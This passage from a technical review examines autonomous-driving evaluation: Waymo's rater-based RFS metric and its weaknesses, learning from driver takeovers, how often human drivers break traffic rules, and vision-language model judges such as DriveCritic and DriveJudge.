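| Efficiency | Needless lane changes, hesitation, or over-reaction to distant or irrelevant road users | 1 |

The deductions add up. When a path has several faults, raters may take off more points at their discretion to reflect how serious the combination is.

In the van example, path A waits behind the van and loses 1 point for hesitation, so it scores 9, or 8 if the rater also considers the braking overly cautious. Path B crosses the solid line with a clear view and scores 8 because it breaks the law. Path C squeezes past with very little room and also scores 8, for a near miss. The scale therefore puts the cautious path at most one point above the other two, and it gives a technical offence on a clear road the same score as a dangerous pass.

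The tie between B and C follows from the weights. A path loses 2 points for a safety fault, the same as for a legal fault or two minor faults. The minor faults also overlap, so one action can count as two. A car that stops for an empty plastic bag has braked unnecessarily and over-reacted to something irrelevant, so it loses 2 points, the same as a car that nearly hits someone.

Safety and reaction time overlap in the same way. A near miss caused by late braking can lose 4 points, while C's near miss loses 2 because the driver chose it in good time, even though the danger to the other person may be equal.

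A path with a single safety fault still has 8 points, above the minimum of 6. Taken literally, this applies to a collision too, since collisions and near misses are listed under safety. A path must lose 5 points to fall below 6, which takes at least three faults. If each dimension counts only once, a path that fails on all five still has 2 points.

Raters must therefore use their discretion to account for differences in severity that the scale leaves out, such as the difference between clipping a wing mirror and running over a pedestrian. But Xu and colleagues allow extra deductions only when a path has several faults. A serious crash usually also involves a late reaction or an offence, so raters can often mark it down further, by as much as they choose. They did use the lower part of the scale, scoring a significant share of the lowest-ranked paths below 6. Nobody outside Waymo can tell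 how much of that came from discretion rather than the standard deductions.

Xu and colleagues describe their approach as more focused on safety than PDMS, the NAVSIM score. They are right that a formula works poorly in these scenes. A program can't easily calculate the time to collision with a flock of birds, and PDMS gives zero to a car that leaves the road to avoid a crash. But the PDMS veto for collisions is much stricter than Waymo's standard deduction of 2 points out of 10.

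Human raters decided whether a path was unsafe or inefficient, but Waymo decided in advance that being unsafe would lower the score twice as much as being inefficient. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether people would weigh the two faults this way themselves. In the simulator studies and the logistic regression on the Reasonable Crowd, by contrast, the weights came from people's choices.

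### Scoring a path that nobody has rated

A planner's path will almost never match one of the three rated paths exactly, so RFS compares their positions 3 and 5 seconds after the critical moment. A rectangle called a trust region surrounds each rated path's position, and a planner's path inside it receives the full rating.

The rectangle is four times as long as it is wide in each direction, because Waymo allows for the difficulty of judging distance from camera images. It also shrinks at low speed. If v is the rated path's initial speed in metres per second, the full tolerances are multiplied by

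scale(v) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6

between 1.4 and 11 m/s. Below that range the scale stays at 0.5, and above it at 1.

| Initial speed | Sideways at 3 s | Lengthwise at 3 s | Sideways at 5 s | Lengthwise at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s (walking pace) | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 0.9 m | 3.6 m |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.69 m | 2.75 m | 1.24 m | 4.95 m |
| 11 m/s or more (about 40 km/h) | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

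Outside the rectangle, the score falls exponentially. For a rated path with score s, the planner's path receives

s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

where e is the error divided by the tolerance, sideways or lengthwise, whichever is larger. The program calculates this for all three rated paths and keeps the highest result. It does so at 3 seconds and again at 5 seconds, averages the two results, and raises the average to 4 if it is lower.

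Suppose the rated path has a score of 8 and starts at 11 m/s or more. The planner's path is 1.5 metres to the side of it at 3 seconds and within tolerance at 5 seconds. No other rated path is near. At 3 seconds, e = 1.5 / 1.0 = 1.5, so the score is

8 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 2.5

At 5 seconds it is 8, and the average is about 5.3.

The score drops very quickly at the edge of the rectangle. If e is the same at both moments, a path near one rated 10 reaches the floor of 4 when e is only 1.4. At 40 km/h, such a path loses no points for a sideways error of 1.0 metre at 3 seconds, but loses 6 points for an error of 1.4 metres. In practice, RFS roughly gives a path the rating of the rated path it matches, or 4 if it matches none.

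A path that stays inside the rectangle can get the same score as the rated path even if it would cause a collision. For example, a car travelling at 11 m/s might be 30.5 metres from a pedestrian. On the rated path, it brakes at 2.2 m/s² and stops after 5 seconds, 3 metres short of the pedestrian. A planner that brakes at 1.7 m/s² would hit the pedestrian at about 4 m/s. But its path is only 2.3 metres too far forward at 3 seconds and 6.3 metres at 5 seconds, so it gets the same score. RFS doesn't check for collisions, and nobody looks at the planner's path.

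The metric also checks the path only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a path that swerves after one second and returns by the third can get full marks. Read literally, the formula lets a planner match one rated path at 3 seconds and another at 5, although no rater judged that combination.

### Good paths outside the rated three

Every unrated manoeuvre gets the same floor score, however good it is. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, all three rated paths turn left and the planner turns right, so it gets 4. In the van example, the raters might have scored waiting, crossing at once and squeezing past. A planner that waited three seconds for an oncoming car and then crossed might match none of these by the fifth second. It would then also get 4, although many people would consider this the best driving.

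Keskar, Trivedi and Greer (2025) object in *MTR-VP* that three paths can't capture the full range of reasonable decisions. Using three is still better than using displacement error, which treats only one path as correct, and RFS also allows one of the three to be rated mediocre.

A floor is a reasonable choice for a path that raters never saw, since a score of 0 would imply that the path was terrible. But the floor of 4 is below the minimum for acceptable driving, so a path is still penalized for being unrated. A planner therefore scores higher by driving like Waymo's path generator than by finding a better solution.

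### Different versions of the formula

The competition rules define RFS differently from the paper, and the description by Keskar and colleagues has further differences.

| | Xu and colleagues | Waymo's competition rules | Keskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated path used | The one that gives the highest score | The closest one | The closest one |
| Exponent outside the rectangle | e − 1 | e − 1 | Error − 0.5, limited to the range 0 to 1 |
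| Floor of 4 | Applies to every path, after averaging | Applies only outside the rectangles | Applies only outside the rectangles |

The choice of rated path can change the score when two rectangles overlap. If a planner's path lies inside both rectangles but is closer to the path rated 6 than to the one rated 9, it scores 9 under the paper's definition and 6 under the competition rules.

Because of the floor, a planner that exactly copies a path rated 2 gets 4 under the paper's definition, the same as for an unrated path. Under the competition rules it gets 2, which is less than it would get for an unrated path. If the program applies the floor at each moment separately, the 2.5 in the worked example becomes 4 and the average rises from 5.3 to 6.

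If Keskar and colleagues' "error" is the same ratio e, their exponent would make the score drop abruptly at the edge of the rectangle. A path just outside would have an exponent of 0.5 and lose more than two thirds of its score, before any floor is applied.

These differences matter for scores that researchers calculate themselves on the validation scenes, and for models trained with RFS as the reward. They don't affect the comparison of planners on the hidden test scenes, because Waymo's server scores every planner there.

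### Attempts to validate the metric

Xu and colleagues tested RFS by changing a planner in ways that should help it in rare scenes. The planner, built on the Gemini Flash language model, was a simplified version of the end-to-end driving model EMMA.

| Planner | RFS |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.14 |
| With training on WOD-E2E scenes | 7.22 |
| With images from several cameras as well | 7.30 |
| With several paths sampled at test time as well | 7.39 |

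The score rose at each step, as Xu and colleagues had expected. But the test relies on each change having made the driving better, which is what a validation should establish. The increases are also small, and they give no margin of error. They don't report the direct test, which would be to show raters the paths that planners propose and check whether paths with a higher RFS get higher ratings.

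The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), adds an experiment in Waymax, a driving simulator, in which the ego vehicle followed fixed paths while other road users reacted to it. The researchers scored the outcomes on collisions, leaving the road, progress, driving the wrong way and similar criteria. The path with the best RFS also had the best simulator score 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path with the best ADE.

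This is better evidence, since it involves consequences that neither metric measures directly. It supports the claim that RFS is better than the other metric at picking a good path, but the researchers go further and call RFS a reliable stand-in for closed-loop safety. No planner drove the ego vehicle, so the experiment was not a full closed-loop test. It is also unclear from the description whether the fixed paths were ones that people had rated or ones that planners had proposed. If they were the rated paths, the experiment tested the raters' judgement but not the formula for new paths.

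This experiment is also hard to reconcile with the argument for RFS. Xu and colleagues introduced human ratings because formulas fail on birds, debris and emergency manoeuvres, but here formulas are used to judge whether the raters are correct. In some of the 18% of disagreements, the raters may have been right and the simulator wrong.

### Scores on the hidden test scenes

Waymo keeps the ratings for the 1,505 test scenes private and ranks planners by their average RFS on each of the 11 scene types. Seo and Joa (2026) report the highest published score, 8.135, in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*. Their system adds a small controller to an existing driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans. The controller adjusts how strongly that reasoning influences the path. *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists RFS and displacement error side by side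 for many earlier planners.

| Planner | RFS | ADE over 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with added controller | 8.135 | – |
| DriveMA-4B | 8.079 | – |
| NTR (two models combined) | 8.046 | 2.64 m |
| RAP (several models combined) | 8.043 | 2.65 m |
| Poutine | 7.986 | 2.74 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 3.57 m |
| HMVLM | 7.737 | 3.07 m |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 2.96 m |
| Waymo's baseline | 7.528 | 3.02 m |
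| DrivePI | 7.516 | 2.91 m |
| MTR-VP | 7.343 | 3.35 m |
| MTR-VP with blank images | 7.341 | 3.35 m |
| OpenEMMA with Qwen | 6.316 | 4.11 m |

The order at the top is uncertain. Li and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random starting values, and the versions scored 7.998 and 7.945. That 0.054 gap is almost as large as Seo and Joa's 0.056 lead over DriveMA-4B, and larger than the gap between DriveMA-4B and RAP. Teams may also submit up to six times every 30 days, so they can try several versions on the test scenes and publish the best.

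Averaging by scene type gives each type the same weight, however many scenes it contains. Keskar and colleagues report separate scores for nine of the 11 types, all but the spotlight and miscellaneous scenes. The planner UniPlan averaged 7.91 on those nine. Its overall score of 7.78 implies an average of about 7.19 on the other two, so scenes that fit no standard category appear to be harder for it.

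### A planner that cannot see

Keskar and colleagues replaced their trained planner's camera images with blank ones, and its test score fell only from 7.343 to 7.341. The planner had learned to rely on the car's recent motion and the route command. This is a failure of the model, as they say, but it also exposes a weakness in the benchmark. When scores are measured from the floor of 4, a planner that can't see the deer, the roadworks or the fallen cyclist still gets about four fifths of the leader's score.

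The choice of critical moment may partly explain this. To avoid a bias from the car's earlier motion, Xu and colleagues told labellers to pick a frame in which the car had already begun to respond, for instance by braking or starting to change lanes. However, the planner receives the car's speed and acceleration up to that frame, so it can often infer the right response without detecting the reason for it. The generous lengthwise tolerance then allows for errors in how hard it brakes.

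Waymo could test this by moving the critical moment to half a second before the car responds, then rescoring both the blind planner and the planners that use their cameras. If only the blind planner's score fell sharply, that would mean the present scores depend a good deal on the hint.

### Closeness to a path and closeness to a good path

Xu and colleagues compared RFS with average displacement error (ADE) over 19 submissions and found that planners that did well on one were only slightly more likely to do well on the other. WayNet had one of the best ADEs, at 2.8 metres, but a much lower RFS than most others. HMVLM had a mediocre ADE and an RFS near the top at the time.

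The link looks stronger among later entries. Across the 13 entries in Li and colleagues' table, the rank correlation between a high RFS and a low ADE is about 0.70. The same five entries lead on both measures, though two of them are versions of NTR. Among the other eight, the correlation is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group this small.

Part of the agreement comes from how ADE is defined. Under the competition rules, it is the distance to the path that raters scored highest, not to the recorded one, so it already reflects human judgement. However, it gives no credit for choosing the second-best manoeuvre, and it penalises even harmless differences from the top-rated path.

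FROST-Drive's average displacement error (ADE) is 3.57 metres, more than half a metre worse than that of Waymo's baseline, but its RFS is 0.33 higher. It may have chosen other acceptable manoeuvres more often. Or it may have made small errors in many scenes and very large ones in a few, since the floor limits how much a large error can lower RFS, while ADE has no such limit. The averages can't distinguish these explanations, and the second would be no reason to prefer FROST-Drive on the road.

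### What Waymo released

Waymo has published ratings for only the 479 validation scenes. It holds back the test ratings for the leaderboard, according to the conference abstract of *WOD-E2E*, which calls the dataset Rare-E2E. Seo and Joa count 478 validation frames with scores, which makes 1,434 public ratings at three paths per frame. The 2,037 training scenes have no ratings. The Reasonable Crowd contains far more judgements, though not from trained raters.

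The small number of rated scenes matters most to researchers who want to train on the ratings, because each validation scene they use for training leaves one fewer for testing. Seo and Joa trained on 120 frames and tested on the remaining 358.

Each rated path comes with one total score, and Waymo's description of the dataset lists no labels for the five dimensions. A total of 8 can result from a safety fault, a legal fault, a late reaction, or needless braking combined with inefficiency. A total of 7 has six possible explanations, even without discretionary deductions. Researchers therefore can't use the public ratings to train a separate reward model for safety or efficiency. They also can't test how different weights would change the ranking, which would be easy with the separate deductions.

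Xu and colleagues don't report how often raters agreed, how many people scored each path or what qualified them as experts. Because each path has only one published score, readers can't distinguish scenes on which raters would have disagreed from scenes on which they would all have agreed.

Two raters who disagree about whether a pass was a near miss will give scores 2 points apart, more than three times the difference between Waymo's baseline and the leader. Random disagreements like this mostly cancel out over 1,505 scenes, but biases that all the raters share do not, and raters trained on the same guidelines are likely to share some. For example, if their training made them lenient towards cautious braking, every planner that brakes early would score higher, and adding scenes would not reveal the bias.

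## Takeovers and recorded driving as evidence of preference

When a driver takes the wheel from an automated car, the driver rejects what the car was about to do and does something else. Engineers can store the takeover as a preference pair, with the driver's correction marked as better, even though the driver gives no score. The driver has a second or two to act, whereas Waymo's raters could move back and forth through a recording before they scored a path.

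In the van example, suppose the car is waiting and the driver takes over and crosses the solid line. The resulting pair ranks path B above path A but doesn't record whether the driver was in a hurry, saw a lorry coming up fast from behind, or needed to reach a turning on the left.

### From one takeover to many preference pairs

Some earlier methods trained the planner to copy the driver only at moments when the driver was in control. But a planner that steers towards a parked car will probably keep doing so for the next few moments. A timely takeover prevents this, so the recording contains no examples of how to recover from it. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with predicted positions, using a six-step method.

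1. Forecast. Once a second, the planner proposes an action, which is a combination of steering and acceleration. A program calculates where the car would go over the next ten time steps (one second) if it held that action.
2. Display. The predicted path appears on the screen as a row of dots.
3. Takeover. If the person expects trouble, they take control for the next second. Otherwise the planner keeps driving.
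4. Record. At every step the person drives, the program stores their action and the action the planner would have taken.
5. Spread. The program predicts where the planner's action would have taken the car over the next four steps (0.4 seconds). It marks the person's action as better than the planner's at the current position and at all four predicted ones.
6. Train. The planner learns to copy the person's recorded actions and to favour the better action in each preference pair.

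Each step of human driving therefore produces five preference pairs, and a one-second takeover produces 50. The person judged only the real position, so the program extrapolates four of every five pairs from a human decision.

For each pair, the training procedure reduces

−ln σ(β [ln π(a_h | s) − ln π(a_n | s)])

where π(a | s) is how likely the planner is to choose action a in situation s, a_h is the person's action, a_n is the planner's, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β ln π as the score. Cai and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the planner is ten times as likely to choose its own action as the person's, the loss is 0.81, and it falls to 0.58 when the odds are reversed.

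Comparing the person's action with the planner's is safer than copying the person's action at predicted positions. If the planner drifts towards a parked car, the person may correct it with gentle steering. If the drift had continued for another 0.4 seconds, the same steering might have been too weak, but it would still have been better than drifting further. In tests with a simulated expert, planners that copied the expert's actions at the predicted positions succeeded on 36% of drives, compared with 81% for the full method.

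Further ahead, the comparison itself becomes unreliable. Cai and colleagues prove that, for small β, the planner's shortfall relative to the person is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε measures how poorly the planner fits the pairs, δ_pref measures how far the pairs differ from those the person would have given at the predicted positions, and δ_dist measures the mismatch between the positions in the pairs and those the planner reaches. Looking further ahead lowers δ_dist but raises δ_pref. In the driving task, success was highest when looking four steps ahead.

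### Twelve minutes with a gamepad

Five university students aged 20 to 30, all with driving licences and video-game experience, trained planners in MetaDrive, a simulator in which the car must reach its destination through heavy traffic. They first practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. In the main experiment, each method used 10,000 time steps, except plain copying, which used 20,000 steps of human driving.

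| Method | Steps driven by the person | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |
| Plain copying | 20,000 | 0% |

PVP was the best of the earlier methods in which the person decides when to take over. In the two DAgger methods, the planner's uncertainty triggers a request for help. The human driver's own success rate was 95%. A session with the new method lasted 12 minutes, and the person was in control for 29% of the steps, or about three and a half minutes if all steps took equally long.

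The method changes both the display and the training, and further tests with the simulated expert separate their effects. When the expert still saw the forecasts but the planner only copied the expert's actions, success was 42%, about half the full method's rate, so the preference pairs account for much of the gain. The method also works without a perfect forecast, reaching 78% success with a simple prediction that assumed all other traffic stood still.

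Cai and colleagues say the display reduces the person's mental effort, but they measured only how much the person drove. Their pictures show safe forecasts in green and forecast collisions in red. If the students saw the same colours, the display partly signalled when to take over, and their takeovers were less independent than they look.

The students were to step in when a predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted, putting safety first and personal taste second. Takeovers get the same label whatever the reason. The study defined success as reaching the destination and did not test whether the students liked the finished planner's driving. The results show that takeovers can teach a planner to get through simulated traffic quickly, but are weak evidence that the planner learned anyone's taste. The method also assumes that the person's correction is always right.

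### Programs in place of the driver

The simulated expert was a neural network trained for 20 million steps. It took over when the forecast showed the car crashing, leaving the road or driving too slowly. With this expert, the new method reached an 80% success rate after 6,000 steps, compared with 56% for PVP after 10,000 and 83% for the expert itself. A formula determined when the expert took over, so this part of the study measures how well the method learns from corrections that are more consistent than a real driver's.

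The "expert takeover data" used for training in *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also comes from a program rather than a person. PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact positions of all road users from the CARLA simulator, takes control for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the planner's by more than a set amount. The planner's success rate rose from 25.35% to 40.83% on 220 difficult routes.

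The steering trigger marks disagreement with PDM-Lite as a mistake. If the planner passes an obstacle on the left and PDM-Lite would have passed it on the right, the planner's choice is labeled the worse option in a preference pair, even if both were safe. Liu and colleagues describe the result as alignment with expert preferences, but the expert is PDM-Lite, which is a program.

### Takeovers that come late or for no reason

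On real roads, some takeovers have nothing to do with the planner. A driver may want to drive for a while, or may see rubbish on the road that the car's sensors missed. When the planner is at fault, its mistake usually comes before the takeover. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,843 takeovers in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt typical cases in CARLA. Training that started from the moment of takeover brought almost no improvement.

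The method searches back for the first moment when another road user did something the planner had rarely met in training, such as a pedestrian speeding up instead of giving way. The planner then practices on varied versions of the scene, starting from the point where that road user appears. It passed 82% of the pedestrian and cyclist cases and 81% of the cut-ins, compared with 55% and 58% after practice on plain replays. When the program picked the starting moment at random, the planner became so cautious that it got stuck in 39% of the pedestrian and cyclist cases.

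If the method finds no unusual behaviour, it classes the takeover as casual and ignores it. Zhou and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy at recognising casual takeovers, but they tested this on 2,400 moments of normal driving that they assumed to be casual takeovers. The figure therefore measures how often the method finds nothing unusual in normal driving. The method can also miss complaints about efficiency. If a driver loses patience and takes over because the car hesitates at an empty junction, the method would discard the takeover because no other road user has behaved unusually.

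### Ranking 133 paths after deployment

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeovers from vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covers 30 seconds before the takeover and 30 seconds after it. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the problems, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacles for 22.3%.

To find out what the car should have done earlier, researchers build a set of candidate paths for each moment. The deployed planner supplies 32, and three randomly altered copies of each bring the total to 128. Five additional paths start the driver's correction between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds sooner.

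A neural network called the scorer then learns to rank the candidates. In normal driving and after a takeover, it learns to favour the candidate closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, the recorded path includes both the car's driving and the driver's late correction, and the scorer learns to score it below the general level of the alternatives. No alternative counts as the right answer. An alternative that scores clearly higher than the recorded path becomes the new example for the planner to copy, which happened for about a third of the moments before takeovers.

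For the ranking test, Ren and colleagues used 15,202 moments of expert driving without takeovers. The scorer again chose among 133 candidate paths, but this time the last five were altered copies of the recorded path.

| How the path was chosen | Average distance from the recorded path over 6 s |
|---|---|
| Closest candidate (best possible) | 0.327 m |
| Ren and colleagues' scorer | 1.564 m |
| Scorer trained on preference pairs only | 1.734 m |
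| Scorer trained to match recorded paths only | 1.745 m |
| Scorer trained on both matching and pairs | 1.911 m |
| Rule-based selection | 3.758 m |
| Random selection | 5.001 m |

The learned scorers have an advantage over the rules in this test because it measures closeness to human driving, which most of the scorers were trained on. The test also contains no takeovers, so it can't show whether a scorer recognises a late correction or finds a better one.

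The closed-loop test is more informative. The researchers rebuilt scenes from other takeover recordings so that they could render what the cameras would see from new positions. The updated planner succeeded in 479 of 587 scenes (81.60%), compared with 416 (70.87%) for the deployed planner and 442 (75.30%) for one that only copied the recorded drives. In unprotected left turns, the updated planner succeeded in 34 of 47 scenes, up from 20.

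A separate comparison tested the assumption behind takeover pairs, that the recorded path is the better of the two. The planner succeeded in 76.31% of scenes when the scorer used this assumption and in 81.39% when it treated the recorded path as suspect. The driver's correction may well be better than what the car was about to do, but it can still be a poor example to learn from if it came too late.

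The size of the improvement depends on the settings. With three earlier versions of each correction instead of five, the success rate was 75.93%, hardly better than copying. Ren and colleagues tested these settings on the same scenes as the main comparison, so if they used those tests to choose the best setting, the result somewhat overstates the improvement. The other traffic followed its recorded path, and the success checks they list cover collisions and valid output, but not traffic rules, comfort or progress. They report no road test of the updated planner.

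### How often drivers break the rules

Recorded driving without automation is weaker evidence of preference than takeovers, because the driver has no automated choice to reject. But if drivers regularly break a rule, they may value it less than its place in a rulebook suggests.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measured following distance and speed in Waymo recordings from six US cities. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translated German traffic law into logic and applied it to merging traffic in Germany and China. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) compared four datasets of mostly urban driving.

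| Study | Rule as measured | How often drivers broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdoll and colleagues | Three-second gap to the car ahead | Under half of drivers |
| Bogdoll and colleagues | Local speed limit | Less than 40% of the time |
| Esterle and colleagues | Enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes | About 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China |
| Esterle and colleagues | Safe gap to the car behind when changing lanes | About one lane change in four |
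| Kurenkov and colleagues | Speed of no more than about 50 km/h | 0.8% to 6.3% of road users |
| Kurenkov and colleagues | At least 2 seconds to collision | At most 0.42% of road users |

Much of the variation comes from the definitions. At 72 km/h, the American three-second recommendation calls for a gap of 60 metres. The German rule calls for enough room to stop, which is 20 metres if both cars can brake equally hard and the driver reacts within a second. A driver who keeps a gap of 30 metres therefore satisfies the German rule but not the American recommendation.

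The choice of which drivers to count also affects the reported violation rates. Bogdoll and colleagues count a driver with nobody ahead as keeping the three-second gap, so the share of violators among drivers who were following someone must be higher than the reported share. For speed, they left out vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit, which makes speeding look more common than it was. They also say that drivers rarely exceeded the limit by more than 25%, but their score of 0.75 corresponds to a speed one third above the limit.

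Kurenkov and colleagues used the same speed threshold everywhere, so 60 km/h counts as too fast even where the limit is 70. Some of their data are plainly wrong, with cars in the Lyft recordings reaching almost 100 metres per second.

### Why drivers break them

A short gap may be a deliberate trade-off, because in dense traffic other cars are likely to move into a three-second gap. The American data give this some support. Nearly 80% of drivers scored at least 0.75 on average (a gap of 2.25 seconds), and hardly any scored below 0.4 (1.2 seconds). Drivers who paid no attention to distance would probably have left more very short gaps.

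The rule itself may be at fault, because it is vague or conflicts with another rule. German law requires "a sufficient distance" and a "substantially higher" speed when overtaking, without giving numbers. It gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way, but where a lane ends, it also requires drivers to let merging cars in one by one. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify which duty takes precedence, so a driver can break one rule by obeying the other.

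The third possibility is carelessness. Kurenkov and colleagues note that human error causes most of the world's 1.19 million annual road deaths, and conclude that human driving is not always worth copying. In Basu's simulator experiment, participants wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did, which also counts against treating driving habits as preferences.

When another car cuts in, the gap shrinks and the program records a violation by the car behind, even though its driver didn't choose the shorter distance. Researchers could use the driver's response to separate the explanations for a short gap. A driver who soon restores the gap presumably values it, while one who keeps the shorter distance either accepts it or hasn't noticed. Showing drivers a clip of their own driving next to one with a longer gap would help distinguish acceptance from inattention.

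Drivers' obedience to traffic rules is just as hard to interpret. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that drivers keep to speed limits better than to safe distances partly because the penalties for speeding are higher. A planner trained on their driving might learn to respect a limit that the drivers would ignore if nobody enforced it.

### Asking the driver afterwards

An annotator who compares two videos has nothing at stake and may underrate a danger that would be frightening from the driver's seat. A driver who takes over on a real road acts under pressure and bears the consequences. But the annotator sees both alternatives, and researchers can ask about one criterion at a time. The categories in Ren and colleagues' recordings describe the situation but not the driver's reason for taking over. A driver who takes over during a lane change may have found it dangerous, pointless or merely jerky.

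The two kinds of evidence could be combined. Ren and colleagues' recordings contain both the planner's intended paths and the driver's correction, so a program could show both to the driver after the trip and ask which was better and why. If the driver prefers the planner's path, the takeover was probably needless. If the driver wishes the correction had begun sooner, the driver's answer would show how late it was, which the scorer currently has to infer. The replay should stop at the moment of takeover to limit hindsight.

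## Formulas and vision-language models in place of human raters

Asking drivers or annotators to judge every path is too slow and expensive for most large experiments, so researchers use a formula such as EPDMS or a vision-language model instead. Two projects involving NVIDIA have measured how well these substitutes agree with people.

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) first scored the recorded human drivers of the NAVSIM benchmark with EPDMS. They reasoned that if the formula matched human judgement, trained drivers should get full marks, but the average on the test scenes was 0.90. The safety terms were at or near 1, while lane keeping and progress averaged 0.87.

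### Pairs chosen to expose the formula

They then built 5,730 pairs based on these two terms, including 1,166 for testing. Each pair consists of the recorded path and one from a fixed library.

- In 663 of the test pairs, one path fails the lane-keeping check but scores at least 0.2 more for progress than the other. Sometimes the recorded driver is the one who strayed from the centre of the lane, and sometimes it is the library path, so a judge can't succeed just by favouring the path that strays.
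- In the other 503, the two paths differ only in progress. The recorded driver scores 0.75 or less, and the library path scores at least 0.2 more.

In one scene, path A moves slightly left to leave a safe gap at the side, while path B stays near the centre of the lane and is needlessly slow. Song and colleagues consider A the better path, but EPDMS scores B higher because of its lane-keeping check. That check has a weight of 2 out of 16 and progress has 5, so a path that fails the check must score 0.4 higher on progress to match one that passes. If A scored 0.95 for progress and B 0.70 (invented numbers), A's total would be 0.86 and B's 0.91.

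The current formula might score this scene correctly, because it waives a check that the recorded driver also failed. According to *DriveFuture* (2026), a paper on a driving model, the earlier code for NAVSIM's second version could still penalize planners in such cases. If A was the recorded path, the waiver would raise its total to 0.98. Song and colleagues chose their pairs by the raw scores, so the corrected code may already have resolved some of the disagreement over lane keeping. The correction does little for the progress-only pairs, because the waiver applies only when the recorded driver scores zero on the check.

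### Whose preferences the labels record

The paper's main author, who had more than five years of research experience in automated driving, labelled all 1,166 test pairs. The author refined a written guideline while labelling, checked that every label followed it, and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. The author preferred the recorded path in 608 of the 663 lane-keeping pairs (92%) and 304 of the 503 progress-only pairs (60%). Song and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single annotator and didn't measure agreement between raters.

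The researchers labeled the 4,564 training pairs differently. For the 2,626 lane-keeping pairs, they marked the recorded path as better. For the 1,938 progress-only pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the better path, following instructions distilled from the author's guideline. GPT-5 had agreed with the author on 82% of the test set. If both methods' error rates carry over to the training pairs, about one training label in eight differs from what the author would have chosen.

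*DriveJudge*, which uses the same test pairs, instead describes the labels as "annotated by GPT-4" and verified by humans. A person checking a model's answer may accept a plausible choice they wouldn't have made themselves, and the labels would then favour judges whose choices resemble the model's. The two papers share two authors, which makes the discrepancy harder to explain. Song and colleagues made the labels, so their account is the better evidence. By their account, "human preference" in the test means the opinion of one researcher, who also helped to design the judge. In the training data, it means a language model's choices and an assumption about recorded drivers.

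### Training the judge

The DriveCritic judge is a version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It receives a wide camera image, a map with the two candidate paths drawn on it, the car's speed and acceleration, the route command, and each path's scores for progress and lane keeping.

The judge's training had two stages. In the first, it learned to produce reasoning like that written by GPT-5, which had been given 1,100 pairs with the correct answers and had written reasoning that led to each one. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for matching the label and using the required format. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose from 48.0% before training to 64.5% after the first stage and 76.0% after the second. EPDMS reached 41.4%, and GPT-5 without the special instructions reached 55.2%.

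The formula, EPDMS, scored below chance, at 41.4%, because of how the researchers chose the pairs. When two paths differ only in progress, EPDMS has to choose the faster one, so it was right on the 199 pairs where the author also chose the faster path and wrong on the other 304. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often EPDMS agrees with people in ordinary traffic.

A better comparison for the judge is a rule that always picks the recorded path. This rule would be right on 912 of the 1,166 pairs (78.2%), slightly more than the trained judge. It cannot compare two planners, because neither path is the recording. But more than half of the training labels came from this rule, so the judge may have learned partly to recognise recorded driving. Testing the judge on pairs in which both paths come from planners would show whether it has learned more than that.

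### A model that chooses the checks

DriveJudge's vision-language model receives four video frames, each with a camera image and a map, and marks seven checks as "useful" or "questionable" for that scene. The checks are lane keeping, driving direction, drivable area, time to collision, collisions, progress and comfort. A program then calculates a score much like EPDMS, but leaves out the questionable checks.

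In the van example, the model might mark lane keeping and driving direction as questionable because the van blocks the lane. Without those two terms, the formula is essentially PDMS, so path B would score about 0.96 even at 30 km/h, where its EPDMS score is zero.

To train the model, the researchers searched NVIDIA's driving recordings for moments when human drivers scored badly on the rules. Annotators then judged whether the driving was reasonable in context and briefly explained why. They labelled 10,732 segments, which the researchers cut into 33,577 two-second windows. Of these windows, 15.3% counted as unreasonable, so the formula's low scores usually did not match the annotators' judgments, at least in scenes chosen for their low scores. Whenever annotators approved of the driving but a check scored it badly, the researchers labelled that check as irrelevant to the scene.

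The test set contained 1,083 windows, 23.3% of them unreasonable. One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable window scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, for which guessing gives 50%. EPDMS reached 58%, and the larger DriveJudge model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 79%. GPT-5.4, which gave a score directly, reached 49%. At one cut-off it classified 77% of the windows correctly, about the same as labelling every window reasonable.

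With the checks, the smaller DriveJudge model, which has 2 billion parameters, reached 78%, whereas a model trained to give a score without them reached 69%. *DriveJudge* attributes the gap to the poor spatial precision of vision-language models, which can miss a car drifting out of its lane on a turn.

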